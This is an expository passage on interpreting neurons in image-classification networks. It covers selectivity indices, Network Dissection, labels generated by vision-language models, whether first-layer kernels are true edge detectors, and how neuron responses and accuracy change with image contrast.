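Rafegas and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, defined one index for colour and another for object class and applied them to a network called VGG-M. The colour index compares a neuron's activations for its top images with its activations for grey versions of the same images. Fu used a different measure, the colour rotation index. It swaps an image's red, green and blue channels in all six possible orders and records how much the response varies:

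colour rotation index = (average standard deviation over the six orders) / (standard deviation over 1,000 photographs)

A first-layer neuron with identical red, green and blue grids scores 0 on the index, because swapping the channels leaves its sum unchanged. In AlexNet, neurons with high scores generally favoured particular colours regardless of shape, while those with low scores favoured patterns that were often grey. A separate experiment supports the index, finding a moderate positive correlation between a neuron's score and how much more strongly it responded to coloured bars than to black and white ones.

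One could define a contrast index in the same way, as one minus the ratio of the response at half contrast to the response at full contrast. For the step from 10 to 50, halving the contrast halves the response of the bare kernel (−1, 0, 1), so the index is 0.5. With the bias of −15 and a ReLU, the response falls to a fifth of its full-contrast value, and the index rises to 0.8 although the weights are the same.

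The choice of images can matter even more. If the right-hand image border is the preferred pattern and the edge is the alternative, the reversed kernel (1, 0, −1) with a ReLU has an index of (50 − 0)/(50 + 0) = 1 on the row 10, 10, 10, 50, 50, 50, but (10 − 40)/(10 + 40) = −0.6 on the mirrored row. An index supports a claim of selectivity only to the extent that its images cover the alternatives, which for a border-aware neuron include ordinary edges in both directions.

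### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the search for what a neuron detects. They assembled Broden, a dataset in which people had mostly marked the pixels belonging to each object, part or material, and a program had named the colour of every pixel. They then treated each neuron as a detector that marks out one of 1,197 concepts.

For each neuron, the procedure finds the threshold that only 0.5% of its activations exceed, counting every position in every image. It enlarges each feature map to the size of the image and marks the pixels above the threshold. It then compares these marked pixels, M, with the pixels L that carry a given label:

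IoU = (pixels in both M and L) / (pixels in M or L or both)

IoU stands for intersection over union. The procedure sums the intersections and the unions separately over all relevant images, then divides the first total by the second. A neuron counts as a detector for a concept if the result exceeds 0.04. If a neuron passes for several concepts, it is named after the one with the highest score.

Labeling neurons by IoU can fail to reveal that a neuron marks the outline of every object and nothing else. If each image is 100 by 100 pixels and contains one square object, 13 pixels on a side, the outline covers 48 pixels, close to 0.5% of the image, and the whole object covers 169. If one image in ten shows a cup, then in every ten images the neuron marks 480 pixels, of which 48 belong to the cup. The union is 480 + 169 − 48 = 601, so the IoU for "cup" is 48/601 = 0.08, and the neuron is labeled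 a cup detector. If only one image in thirty shows a cup, the IoU is 0.03, which is too low for the neuron to get that label.

A neuron that detects edges, boundaries or the image border could not get the right label from Broden, because the dataset's concepts are all scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Bau and colleagues also ignored distinctions of position, such as "left" and "top", when merging labels. They acknowledge that a neuron will score badly if its concept is missing from the dataset. A program could derive object boundaries from the places where one marked region meets another, but texture boundaries would need new images because Broden's texture labels apply to whole pictures.

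The effect of the missing words shows up in their own evaluation. They took an AlexNet trained to recognise places and asked people whether a phrase described the highlighted patches in a neuron's top 15 images. Considering only neurons for which people had already agreed on a description, raters accepted this share of labels:

| Layer | Network Dissection | Human description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 82% |
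| 2 | 56% | 76% |
| 3 | 54% | 83% |
| 4 | 59% | 82% |
| 5 | 71% | 91% |

The gap is widest in the first layer, where edge detectors are most common. Bau and colleagues attribute the low figure for that layer to a shortage of suitable low-level concepts. In the fourth layer, the procedure labelled one neuron "crosswalk" that a person had labelled "horizontal lines". Someone who saw only the automatic label would have counted the neuron as an object detector.

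A high score still needs a separate test of selectivity. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, ran one on a VGG-16 trained to classify places. They replaced the human markings with a segmentation network that covered 1,825 concepts, and raised the share of marked activations to 1%. One last-layer neuron matched airplanes with an IoU of 0.09, hardly more than the imaginary outline neuron's score for cups. They then used the neuron's peak activation to separate airplanes from other objects in ImageNet, which the network had not seen in training. It reached 85.6% accuracy, with the two groups weighted equally, where guessing would give 50%. The outline neuron would fail such a test for cups, because other objects have outlines too. (The researchers also removed neurons to see whether the network relied on them.)

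### Labels from vision-language models

Newer methods replace the fixed list of concepts with a vision-language model, a network that can describe images in words. Such a model could write "vertical edge" or "where fur meets a smooth background", but most methods show it only the images that activate the neuron most. It therefore can't reliably tell the feature the neuron responds to from other features those images share.

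Bouanani and colleagues add "contrastive" images, where the term refers to comparing images, not to visual contrast. For each top image, they use CLIP to find the most similar image that activates the neuron below its average. CLIP converts images and phrases into lists of numbers so that matching ones lie close together. They then show a vision-language model nine top images and their nine partners, and ask what all the top images have that the partners lack. In a test on 200 features, this method produced 529 different labels out of 600, compared with 390 when the model saw only top images.

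To choose among candidate labels, they also subtract each partner from its top image. If p and n are the CLIP vectors of the two, both of length 1, the adjusted vector is

v = p − γ (p · n) n

With γ = 1, this removes the component of p along n. The method adds up the adjusted vectors, giving more weight to images with higher activations, and picks the label whose vector best matches the total.

To score a label, they used an image generator to make pictures of it, then divided the neuron's average activation on those pictures by its highest activation on a set of photographs. They compared their method with SemanticLens and CLIP-Dissect, which rely on the images that activate a neuron most, and with Linear Explanations, which uses the whole range of activations. The table gives average scores for 200 neurons from a late stage of each network, first with only ImageNet-21k class names as candidate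 labels and then with labels from the image comparisons added.

| Method | ResNet-50, class names | ResNet-50, added labels | ResNet-101, class names | ResNet-101, added labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticLens | 28.2% | 34.1% | 35.3% | 39.8% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 31.1% | 38.9% | 36.2% | 40.3% |
| Linear Explanations | 31.0% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 36.9% |
| Contrastive method (γ = 1) | 34.4% | 41.2% | 37.1% | 41.7% |

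The standard errors are about two percentage points, so the advantage over CLIP-Dissect on ResNet-101 is slight. Linear Explanations did best on another measure, the correlation between a neuron's activations and the estimated presence of its label in real photographs. Subtraction can also remove too much. The method labeled a feature for elephants "elephant tree" because the partner images showed other animals and it removed what they had in common. Setting γ to 0.5 restored the label "African elephant".

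The scoring of labels of this kind is still unsettled, and the 2025 paper *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* offers a framework and sanity checks for judging them.

Bouanani and colleagues did not test edge or contrast neurons, since all the convolutional neurons they tested come from late layers. Their method would also need to change for such neurons, because it averages each feature map into one number, which discards the position of the response. A neuron that is active only along the image border can have the same average as one that is active only in the middle.

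Suitable partner images are also hard to find. To isolate a boundary, the partner would have to show the same cup on the same table without a visible boundary between them, and photograph collections are unlikely to contain such an image. An experimenter could create partners by matching the brightness, colour or texture of the cup and table, one property at a time.

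## Do trained networks contain true edge detectors?

Researchers routinely call first-layer neurons edge detectors. Minh Le and Subhradeep Kayal dispute this in *Revisiting Edge Detection in Convolutional Neural Networks* (preprint December 2020, peer-reviewed conference version 2021). They argue that no first-layer neuron can represent edges properly, and that popular networks such as VGG-16 and ResNet capture edges poorly. The first claim follows mathematically from their definition of an edge detector, while the second rests on experiments and is less certain.

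### What an edge detector must ignore

Le and Kayal note that the textbook definition of an edge leaves open how bright the patch is overall, which colour channel changes, and whether the change runs from dark to light or from light to dark. They therefore require a detector to ignore all of these, and they propose a neuron that does:

activation = b + Σ_c α_c · | w · (p_c − mean of p_c) |

Here p_c is the patch in colour channel c, w is a grid of weights shared by all channels, α_c is a positive weight for channel c, and b is the bias. The dot means multiplying matching entries and summing the results. Subtracting the patch's mean removes its overall brightness, and has the same effect as shifting the weights in w so that they sum to zero. Sharing w makes every channel respond to the same shape. The absolute value removes the direction of the change and stops one channel from cancelling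 another.

An ordinary neuron can have a zero-sum kernel and the same grid in every channel, but it doesn't take an absolute value. The table compares the two kinds of neuron. Both apply the Prewitt kernel for vertical edges to the red, green and blue channels, with a weight of ⅓ per channel and no bias.

| Patch of nine pixels | Ordinary neuron, before ReLU | Designed neuron |
|---|---|---|
| All pixels 10 in every channel | 0 | 0 |
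| Right column 50, the rest 10, in every channel | 120 | 120 |
| Right column 10, the rest 50, in every channel | −120 | 120 |
| Right column green, the rest red (50 in that channel, 10 in the others) | 0 | 80 |
| Three pixels in the bottom right corner 210, the rest 10, in every channel | 400 | 400 |

After a ReLU, the ordinary neuron gives the same output for the reversed edge and the red-green edge as for a flat patch. Different grids for red and green would let it respond to the red-green edge, but it would still not respond if the two colours were swapped.

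The last row shows a problem with both neurons. A strong diagonal edge scores more than three times as high as a weaker edge at the orientation the kernel fits, because the formula doesn't correct for edge strength. Training also determines the shape of w, so a neuron can satisfy the formula but detect lines, corners or spots. The requirements are better read as necessary but not sufficient conditions for an edge detector.

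Much of the conflict with common usage is about words. People who call a Prewitt or Sobel kernel an edge detector don't expect its raw output to ignore direction, and in image processing the kernel is often only a first step. The Canny method, which *The Shape of Events* (Kihara, Yasuki and Taki, 2026) used to turn photographs into edge maps, computes the size of the brightness gradient from Sobel outputs, then thins the result and applies thresholds. Taking the size discards direction, much as the absolute value does in the designed neuron. A first-layer neuron can do the first step of this procedure and could reasonably be called an edge filter. Whether later layers perform the remaining steps is a factual question.

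### Why one weighted sum is not enough

To prove their first claim, Le and Kayal consider the task of telling edges of any colour from random noise. They reduce each patch to three numbers: the differences in average red, green and blue between its two halves. On a scale from 0 to 1, an edge has differences of at least 0.4, in either direction. For noise, more than 99.7% of patches have all three differences inside a box between −0.4 and 0.4. A weighted sum with a threshold makes one flat cut through this space, and no flat cut can put the box on one side and everything around it on the other. (They define an edge as a difference in at least two channels but assume all three in the proof. The argument works either way.)

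Photographic negatives give a shorter proof. If pixels run from 0 to 1, the negative of a patch p is 1 − p, and for any weights w and bias b:

(w · p + b) + (w · (1 − p) + b) = 2 · (w · ½ + b)

The right-hand side is twice the response to a uniform mid-grey patch. If an edge scores above the grey patch, its negative scores equally far below it. Noise scores are spread evenly around the grey patch's score. If edges and their negatives are equally common, a threshold above that score misses at least half the edges. A threshold below it accepts at least half the noise. With equal numbers of edges and noise patches, no single weighted sum can be right more than 75% of the time.

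Le and Kayal trained a single neuron on such patches, using 5×5 pixels and edges at 45°. After 1,000 updates its accuracy was 50%, no better than guessing. When they added a hidden layer of 3×3 filters with ReLU, accuracy rose to 92% with one filter, 98.5% with two and 99.9% with three. One designed neuron also reached 99.9%. The 92% may be partly due to using noise as the alternative, since a filter can do well by responding to the roughness of noise instead of to the edge.

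### Edges against noise in VGG-16

A network that can represent edges won't necessarily learn to, so Le and Kayal tested a VGG-16 pretrained on ImageNet. For each of several angles, they generated 10,000 edges in random colours and 10,000 noise patches. They counted a neuron as predicting an edge when its activation exceeded a threshold. They chose the best threshold for each neuron using the test data, so the results are upper bounds. The table gives the accuracy of the best neuron in each layer at that layer's worst and best angles.

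| Convolutional layer | Worst angle | Best angle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.7% | 56.3% |
| 2 | 60.0% | 62.6% |
| 3 | 87.1% | 98.1% |
| 4 | 82.0% | 96.8% |
| 5 | 80.8% | 92.5% |

(The caption of the original table names CIFAR-10 as the training data, but the text describes an ImageNet network and gives its ImageNet accuracy.)

Overall, 60.9% of neurons could predict edges of some orientation better than chance, and 18.0% reached 75% accuracy. There was no set threshold, so the share of neurons that count as edge detectors depends on the accuracy required. Responses also varied with colour. In 14.9% of cases among the better-than-chance neurons, the standard deviation of the response was larger than its mean.

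The first-layer result is expected from the mathematics. The second-layer result is more informative, because a second-layer neuron could combine several first-layer neurons, yet even the best one barely passed 60%. From the third layer on, the best neurons do well, which is hard to reconcile with a general claim that VGG-16 captures edges poorly.

Edges are also easy to distinguish from noise, so a neuron that responds to any smooth patch would pass this test even if it responded just as strongly to a patch with no edge. Le and Kayal found third-layer neurons that preferred one orientation, as some cells in the visual cortex of cats and monkeys do, but many others had no clear preference. If the negative examples also included flat patches and edges at the wrong angle, the test would distinguish these kinds of neurons. It would still be less meaningful in higher layers, where the receptive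 fields are larger than the stimuli.

### Several neurons together

Two ordinary neurons can supply the missing absolute value, because

|x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

If two ReLU neurons have opposite kernels, a later neuron that adds their outputs responds equally to an edge and its reverse. Six first-layer neurons, one such pair each for red, green and blue, and one second-layer neuron reproduce the designed neuron exactly.

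Trained networks learn opposite kernels. *Understanding and Improving Convolutional Neural Networks via Concatenated Rectified Linear Units* (Shang, Sohn and colleagues, 2016) paired each AlexNet kernel with the kernel in the same layer closest to its negative. First-layer kernels were much closer to exact opposites than random kernels would be, and the effect faded in later layers. Le and Kayal found a similar pair in the first layer of a VGG trained on CIFAR-10, where one kernel had a 45° edge from deep orange to light blue and another had the same edge from light orange to deep blue.

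Shang and colleagues suspected that ReLU caused the pairs of opposite kernels, because it discards negative results and a network that needs them must learn a second kernel. They changed the activation so that each neuron output both max(0, x) and max(0, −x). When they did this in the first four layers of an ImageNet network, the opposite pairs disappeared from those layers, which is good evidence for their explanation.

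Some later neurons combine opposite kernels. The AlexNet neuron that Fu tested with a light and a dark square is one example, and InceptionV1 has others in its second layer. But networks also use opposite kernels in other ways. When Shang and colleagues compared the next layer's weights for a neuron's two outputs, the average correlation was 0.37 for the first layer, whereas it would be 1 if the next layer used only the absolute value.

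They also tried absolute values directly in the first four layers of an ImageNet network. The error rate was 41.1%, compared with 41.8% for ReLU and 39.8% for the version that kept both outputs. That last network was slightly larger, so the comparison isn't quite even. Still, direction seems to be useful for classifying photographs, so there is little reason for a network trained on that task to discard it as early as a strict edge detector would.

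### Building the requirements into a network

Le and Kayal next replaced the first layer of two networks with their designed neurons. One was a shortened VGG for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and the other was a modified ResNet-18 for Tiny ImageNet, which has 200. They trained ten copies of each version and tested them on ordinary images, on negatives, and on images with randomly shifted colours. Some versions also had colour-shifted images in their training data. The average accuracies were:

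| Network | Ordinary images | Negatives | Shifted colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 82.8% | 32.7% | 61.4% |
| VGG, designed neurons | 77.5% | 76.3% | 73.2% |
| VGG, colour-shift training | 82.3% | 51.3% | 80.5% |
| VGG, both | 81.1% | 81.1% | 80.4% |
| ResNet | 52.4% | 11.6% | 31.0% |
| ResNet, designed neurons | 44.1% | 42.5% | 33.6% |
| ResNet, colour-shift training | 48.6% | 19.7% | 46.7% |
| ResNet, both | 42.3% | 41.6% | 41.2% |

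The gain on negatives is very large but follows almost directly from the design. A negative flips the sign of every difference within a patch, and taking the absolute value removes the sign. In the CIFAR-10 network, the designed neurons' activations changed by about one part in ten million, so the later layers received practically the same input. In the Tiny ImageNet network, the change was 30%, which the formula doesn't predict and Le and Kayal don't explain. It was still less than half the 72% change in the second layer of the ordinary ResNet.

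Any first layer that ignores direction would have this advantage, whether or not its neurons detected edges. The designed neurons were not clearly better at telling edges from noise than the second layer of the ordinary networks. They scored 86.9% on CIFAR-10 and 81.3% on Tiny ImageNet, compared with 84.8% and 86.9% for the ordinary networks. Their responses varied less across edges of different colours, and Le and Kayal report correlations of −0.96 and −0.99 between this variation and robustness to negatives. But the networks fall into two groups, those with designed neurons and those without, and almost any property that separates the groups would correlate strongly with robustness.

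The results for shifted colours are more mixed. On Tiny ImageNet, the designed neurons alone raised accuracy by less than three percentage points, while training an ordinary ResNet on shifted colours raised it by almost 16. This training hardly changed how consistently the early neurons responded to edges, so Le and Kayal infer that the higher layers learned to handle the variation.

The designed neurons also reduced accuracy on ordinary images, probably more because they discard colour than because they discard direction, since absolute values did little harm in Shang's early layers. Le and Kayal suggest that ordinary networks exploit colour shortcuts, such as green for frogs and deer, and that existing architectures suit ordinary first layers. They also made feature visualisations of the last convolutional layer in two VGG networks on CIFAR-10, one with designed neurons (78.4% accuracy)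 and one without (83.2%). The ordinary network's visualisations had large areas of vivid colour, while those of the network with designed neurons had paler colours, often in thin lines. *Edge Detectors Can Make Deep Convolutional Neural Networks More Robust* (2024) later put edge-detecting kernels in a separate branch that can be added to a network.

### Colour dependence in a recent test

Kihara and colleagues' 2026 experiments help show how far neurons depend on colour, though they did not repeat the test of edges against noise. The team rotated the hues of an image and compared the feature maps of a ResNet-34 trained on ImageNet. Many first-layer neurons changed substantially, though the team gives no count. They then trained a second ResNet-34 on the same photographs to match the predictions of a network that had learned from event cameras, which record only changes in brightness. Very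 few of its early neurons changed with hue. The red, green and blue grids of its first-layer kernels had an average correlation of 0.75, compared with 0.55 in the ordinary network.

An ordinary first layer can therefore become much less dependent on colour without special neurons, although each neuron still computes a weighted sum and its output still depends on direction. This second network was less accurate than the ordinary one on colour photographs (53.5% compared with 73.9%), but its accuracy fell by only about one percentage point when the photographs were turned grey, while the ordinary network's fell to 62.4%.

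A third network learned from both the correct labels and the event-camera predictions. Its first-layer correlation was 0.54, no higher than the ordinary network's, yet it lost only five points when the photographs were turned grey. Evidently a network can become more robust to a loss of colour without its first-layer kernels treating the three channels more alike. This weakens the case that the first layer causes ordinary networks' colour problems.

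## How do neurons respond when image contrast changes?

In the simplest case, a neuron's activation rises linearly with contrast, so a strong edge at the wrong angle can activate it more than a faint edge at the right angle. Yet some networks still correctly label photographs that have lost most of their contrast. Researchers have looked for a layer that makes this possible, but the evidence for any particular layer is weak. Training on low-contrast images has a much clearer effect.

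### The simplest case

Halving an image's contrast halves the response of a zero-sum kernel, and in general lowering the contrast to a fraction c turns a response of r into c·r. With a bias b and a ReLU, the activation is

max(0, c·r + b)

For r = 4 and b = −1, the activation is 3 at full contrast, 1 at half contrast and 0 at a quarter. This neuron responds only when the contrast c is above −b/r, or 0.25, so its negative bias sets a contrast threshold. With a bias of 1, the activations at the same contrasts are 5, 3 and 2, and the neuron outputs 1 even on a blank patch.

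When a kernel's weights don't sum to zero, the patch's average brightness acts as a second bias, so the contrast threshold depends on that brightness.

In later layers, a neuron's response can level off instead of rising in a straight line with contrast. Suppose one neuron outputs 4c at contrast c and another outputs max(0, 4c − 2). A neuron in the next layer that subtracts the second output from the first gives 1 at a quarter of full contrast, 2 at half and 2 at full. *Comparing CNNs and the brain*, a conference abstract, reports such levelling off in some layers, especially late ones. The effect was stronger for images with the mix of coarse and fine detail typical of natural scenes.

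### Dividing by the activity of other neurons

Cells in the visual cortex level off at high contrast, whereas a convolution followed by a ReLU does not, as *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) points out. Vision scientists often model the levelling off with divisive normalisation, which divides each neuron's response by the pooled activity of a group of neurons. In one common version, Eᵢ is the square of neuron i's response after a ReLU, and

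normalised response = Eᵢ / (σ² + Σⱼ Eⱼ)

The constant σ² determines how soon the response levels off. The table compares this response with those of the simpler neurons for r = 4. In the last row, σ² is 1 and the pool contains the neuron itself and one other that responds equally.

| Contrast | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Bias of −1 and ReLU | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
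| Divisive normalisation | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.12 |

Between full and quarter contrast, the neuron with no bias loses 75% of its response and the normalised one loses 31%.

Division also makes a response depend on the background. If a pattern gives E = 1 in one neuron and 0 in the other, the first neuron's normalised response is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. Adding a texture that gives E = 9 in the other neuron reduces it to 1/(1 + 1 + 9) = 0.09. People also find a pattern harder to see against a textured background, an effect called masking. According to *Cortical Divisive Normalization from Wilson-Cowan Neural Dynamics* (2019), the reduction is greater when the background resembles the pattern in orientation and fineness.

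AlexNet has a divisive step in its first two layers. *Correspondence of Deep Neural Networks and the Brain for Visual Textures* (2018) gives the formula, which divides each activation by a term based on the squared activations of five neurons at the same position. *Integrating Flexible Normalization into Mid-Level Representations of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) applied a more elaborate version to individual neurons in AlexNet's second layer. *Image Segmentation via Divisive Normalization* (2024) trained a network with four divisive layers whose response to a pixel depended on the pixels around it. But a divisive step doesn't guarantee that a network's labels will stay the same when contrast changes, a property called contrast invariance. AlexNet was the least robust of the eight networks that Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner tested in 2018.

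### Why batch normalisation doesn't adjust to each image

Many later networks use batch normalisation, which Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced to speed up training. During training, it subtracts a neuron's average response over a small batch of images and divides by the standard deviation. It then applies a learned scale γ and shift β:

output = γ · (response − μ)/s + β

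That looks like a correction for contrast. At test time, however, μ and s are constants estimated from the training data. A response of c·r becomes

(γ/s) · c·r + (β − γμ/s)

which is again a multiple of c plus a fixed bias. For example, with μ = 1, s = 1, γ = 1 and β = 0, the neuron with r = 4 outputs 3, 1 and 0 after a ReLU, exactly as it did with a bias of −1. Ioffe and Szegedy wanted the output for an image to depend on that image alone, without any influence from others in the batch. They also noted that computing the statistics from a single example would discard the absolute scale of the activations.

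Instance normalisation computes μ and s from each image's own feature map, both in training and at test time (explained in *PSDNorm*, 2025, a paper on classifying sleep recordings). If lowering the contrast multiplies the whole map by c, it also multiplies μ and s by c, and the factor cancels. The example neuron then gives 3 at every contrast, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Batch normalisation instead normalises a low-contrast image with constants that suit the training images. *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm* (2021) discusses how a mismatch of this general kind can reduce accuracy.

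### Eight networks at eleven levels of contrast

In their 2018 experiment, Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner took the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set and made versions at 1, 3, 5, 7, 10, 13, 15, 30, 50, 75 and 100% contrast. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the formula was

new pixel = c · old pixel + (1 − c)/2

Lowering contrast by blending the image with mid-grey also brightens dark photographs. An average brightness of 0.2 becomes 0.47 at 10% contrast, which affects the response of any kernel whose weights don't sum to zero.

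Inception-V3 kept most of its accuracy down to about 15% contrast, and VGG-16, VGG-19 and a VGG-16 variant called VGG-16-3C did so down to about 40%. The accuracy of ResNet-50, ResNet-101, GoogLeNet and AlexNet fell quickly as contrast decreased. Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner found that the robust networks have at least two convolutional layers before the first max-pooling step, while the others have one. Max-pooling keeps only the highest activation in each small block of a feature map.

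They then looked for the source of the robustness in the first five convolutional layers, since AlexNet has only five. At every position, they recorded which neuron in the layer was most active. They then compared these records between pairs of contrast levels at which the network gave the same label. The score is the share of positions where the most active neuron stayed the same, so a score of 1 means it never changed.

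| Network | Layers before first max-pooling | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-V3 | 3 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| VGG-19 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| VGG-16 | 2 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| VGG-16-3C | 4 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| ResNet-50 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.91 |
| ResNet-101 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
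| GoogLeNet | 1 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| AlexNet | 1 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

In all four robust networks, the last layer before the first max-pooling has the lowest score and the fifth layer has the highest. In Inception-V3's third layer, more than two thirds of the winners at 10% contrast differed from those at full contrast. Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner concluded that the layer before max-pooling absorbs the variation in contrast and keeps it from reaching the output.

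### Does one early layer remove the variation?

This conclusion doesn't follow from the scores. If a layer removed the effect of contrast, its output would vary less than its input, but a layer whose winners change a great deal passes that change on to the next layer. If anything removes the variation, it must be max-pooling or a later layer.

The same table contains a counterexample. ResNet-50's fourth layer scores 0.55, lower than any of the supposedly absorbing layers, and its fifth layer recovers to 0.91. By the same reasoning, ResNet-50 should be robust, but it is not. ResNet-101 isn't robust either, even though its fifth layer scores 0.92, well above VGG-19's 0.79.

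Which neuron wins is also a poor measure of how strongly neurons respond to contrast. Suppose a neuron with r = 4 and b = −1 competes with one that has r = 2 and no bias. The first wins by 3 to 2 at full contrast, but the second wins by 0.5 to 0 at quarter contrast. If neither neuron has a bias, the first wins at every contrast, even though both lose three quarters of their activation at quarter contrast. The score therefore partly reflects how much biases differ between neurons.

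Networks without biases show that the score is a poor measure of contrast invariance. *Scalar Invariant Networks with Zero Bias* (Geng, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proves that multiplying the input of such a network by any positive number leaves its label unchanged. Convolution, ReLU and pooling each multiply their output by the same number, so all the class scores scale equally and the highest stays highest. The researchers also trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet without biases, replacing batch normalisation, whose constants would act as biases. Its accuracy was 73.8% at every input scale they tried, down to one ten-thousandth. The accuracy of the version with biases fell from 75.4% at the original scale to 66.7% at a quarter of that scale, 47.3% at a tenth and 3.4% at a fortieth.

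In the network without biases, every activation falls in proportion to the scale of the input, and no layer removes the effect of the contrast change. The most active neuron at each position stays the same, so every layer would score 1. A network can therefore be perfectly invariant without the kind of layer that Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner proposed.

Multiplying pixel values isn't always the same as lowering contrast. If black is zero, multiplying the row 10, 10, 10, 50, 50, 50 by one half gives 5, 5, 5, 25, 25, 25, which is darker but has the same Michelson contrast. The two operations match only if the network first subtracts the value the image fades towards, such as mid-grey. The accuracy figures of Geng and colleagues therefore can't be compared directly with those from the contrast experiments.

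### Matched networks with one factor changed

The eight networks of 2018 also differed in how other researchers had trained them, so any of those differences could have caused the gap in robustness. Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner (2019), in *Manifestation of Image Contrast in Deep Networks*, addressed this by training their own networks. They used three architectures, InceptionV3, ResNet50 and DenseNet201, and kept the image order, preprocessing and starting weights as similar as possible. They varied four factors:

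- the architecture
- the number of convolutional layers before the first max-pooling (one, two or three)
- the optimiser, which is the rule for adjusting weights during training (Adam or stochastic gradient descent)
- whether the training images had random contrast between 1 and 100%

Training with random contrast improved robustness to low contrast by far the most. Networks trained this way kept their full accuracy down to 5% contrast and about half of it at 1%. Among the other networks, those trained with Adam did better at low contrast, although the two optimisers also had different learning rates. Architecture made little difference. Extra layers before max-pooling helped only slightly, so the 2018 pattern explains at best a small part of the robustness.

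Networks that other people had already trained could also become robust. Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner tested thirteen of them at seven contrast levels, then trained five for another five passes through the data with random contrast. Accuracy for three of the five, before and after, was:

| Network | 100% contrast | 15% | 5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3, original | 77% | 74% | 49% | 0% |
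| InceptionV3, retrained | 77% | 77% | 75% | 60% |
| ResNet50, original | 74% | 40% | 7% | 0% |
| ResNet50, retrained | 74% | 74% | 71% | 52% |
| VGG16, original | 70% | 53% | 15% | 1% |
| VGG16, retrained | 71% | 70% | 65% | 50% |

For ResNet50, most of the gain came in the first pass. None of the five networks lost accuracy at full contrast.

Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner compared each original network's weights with those of its retrained version. The correlation was above 0.999, and the average absolute difference ranged from 0.0004 in VGG16 to 0.0025 in MobileNetV2. They described this difference as about 1% of the weights' typical range, which they put on the order of 0.01, but it is closer to 4 to 25% of 0.01. The first few layers tended to change most.

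Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner also compared individual neurons in the original and retrained networks. In ResNet50, the only neurons whose weights had a correlation of 0.75 or less with the original were in layers named "branch_2c", whose 1×1 kernels only mix feature maps. Most of these layers also stood out when the researchers compared activations in the two versions. But this pattern was equally strong for low-contrast images that the original network recognised and for images that only the retrained network recognised. Similarly, the 2018 winner scores in VGG16 fell with contrast by the same amount whether or not the network still gave the right label. The researchers acknowledged that they had not found the mechanism.

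Biases may be part of the explanation. A neuron with r = 4 and b = −0.1 outputs 3.9 at full contrast and 0.1 at 5% contrast. Removing the bias raises the output by less than 3% at full contrast but doubles it at 5%. Very small changes in bias can therefore have a large effect on how a network handles faint photographs while barely affecting how it handles ordinary ones. The bias-free ResNet-50 fits this explanation, but the weight comparison can't confirm it because it doesn't give separate figures for biases or batch normalisation constants.

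### Contrast sensitivity functions

A contrast sensitivity function describes the faintest pattern an observer can detect at each spatial frequency, which is the number of cycles in a given distance. The patterns are usually gratings, stripes whose brightness rises and falls smoothly. Sensitivity is one divided by the threshold contrast, the lowest contrast the observer can detect. For brightness contrast, the human curve is an inverted U that peaks at a few cycles per degree of visual angle. *Modeling neural contrast sensitivity functions in human visual cortex* (Roelofzen, Daghlian and colleagues, 2025) defines a counterpart for a population of neurons.

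One neuron can have an inverted U too. If a grating has amplitude a and f cycles per pixel, the kernel (−1, 0, 1) gives an output that swings between 2a·sin(2πf) and its negative. With a bias of −1 and a ReLU, the neuron responds only if a is above 1/(2·sin(2πf)), so its sensitivity, in terms of a, is

2 · sin(2πf)

The kernel's response is 1 at a twelfth of a cycle per pixel, 2 at a quarter and 1 again at five twelfths. It falls to zero for both a uniform patch and the finest possible grating. A kernel with only three weights can therefore produce an inverted U, so that shape alone is weak evidence that a network resembles human vision.

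Studies of networks have mostly measured many neurons together. The 2018 winner scores describe layers, while the 2019 study combined whole-network accuracy with comparisons of individual neurons. In *Contrast sensitivity function in deep networks*, Akbarinia, Morgenstern and Gegenfurtner (2023) took 240 trained networks, left their weights unchanged, and trained a linear classifier on the features to identify which of two natural photographs had higher contrast. They then used the classifier to detect which of two images contained a grating.

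As in people, the resulting curves formed an inverted U for brightness, and for colour they were highest for coarse patterns. Networks trained to remove noise or reconstruct their input matched the human curve best, but those trained to recognise objects also resembled it. Every architecture showed this resemblance, though at different depths. This shows that the features contain enough information to produce such a curve, but the classifier may combine neurons in a way that the network itself never does.

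An earlier paper, *Contrast Sensitivity Functions in Autoencoders* (2021), used networks that reconstruct images to examine how far low-level visual tasks explain the human contrast sensitivity curve.

### Comparisons with human vision since 2025

Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics of the human visual system?*, objected that a classifier trained to compare contrast biases the result. They tested 45 image encoders without one. An encoder is the part of a model that turns an image into features. For each pair of images, such as a faint grating and a uniform field, they treated all the features as one long vector T or R and measured the angle between the two:

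difference = (1/π) · arccos( T·R / (|T| |R|) )

The angle between two feature vectors describes the vectors as a whole, not individual neurons. It also stays the same if every activation in one image doubles, so it doesn't measure changes that scale all activations equally.

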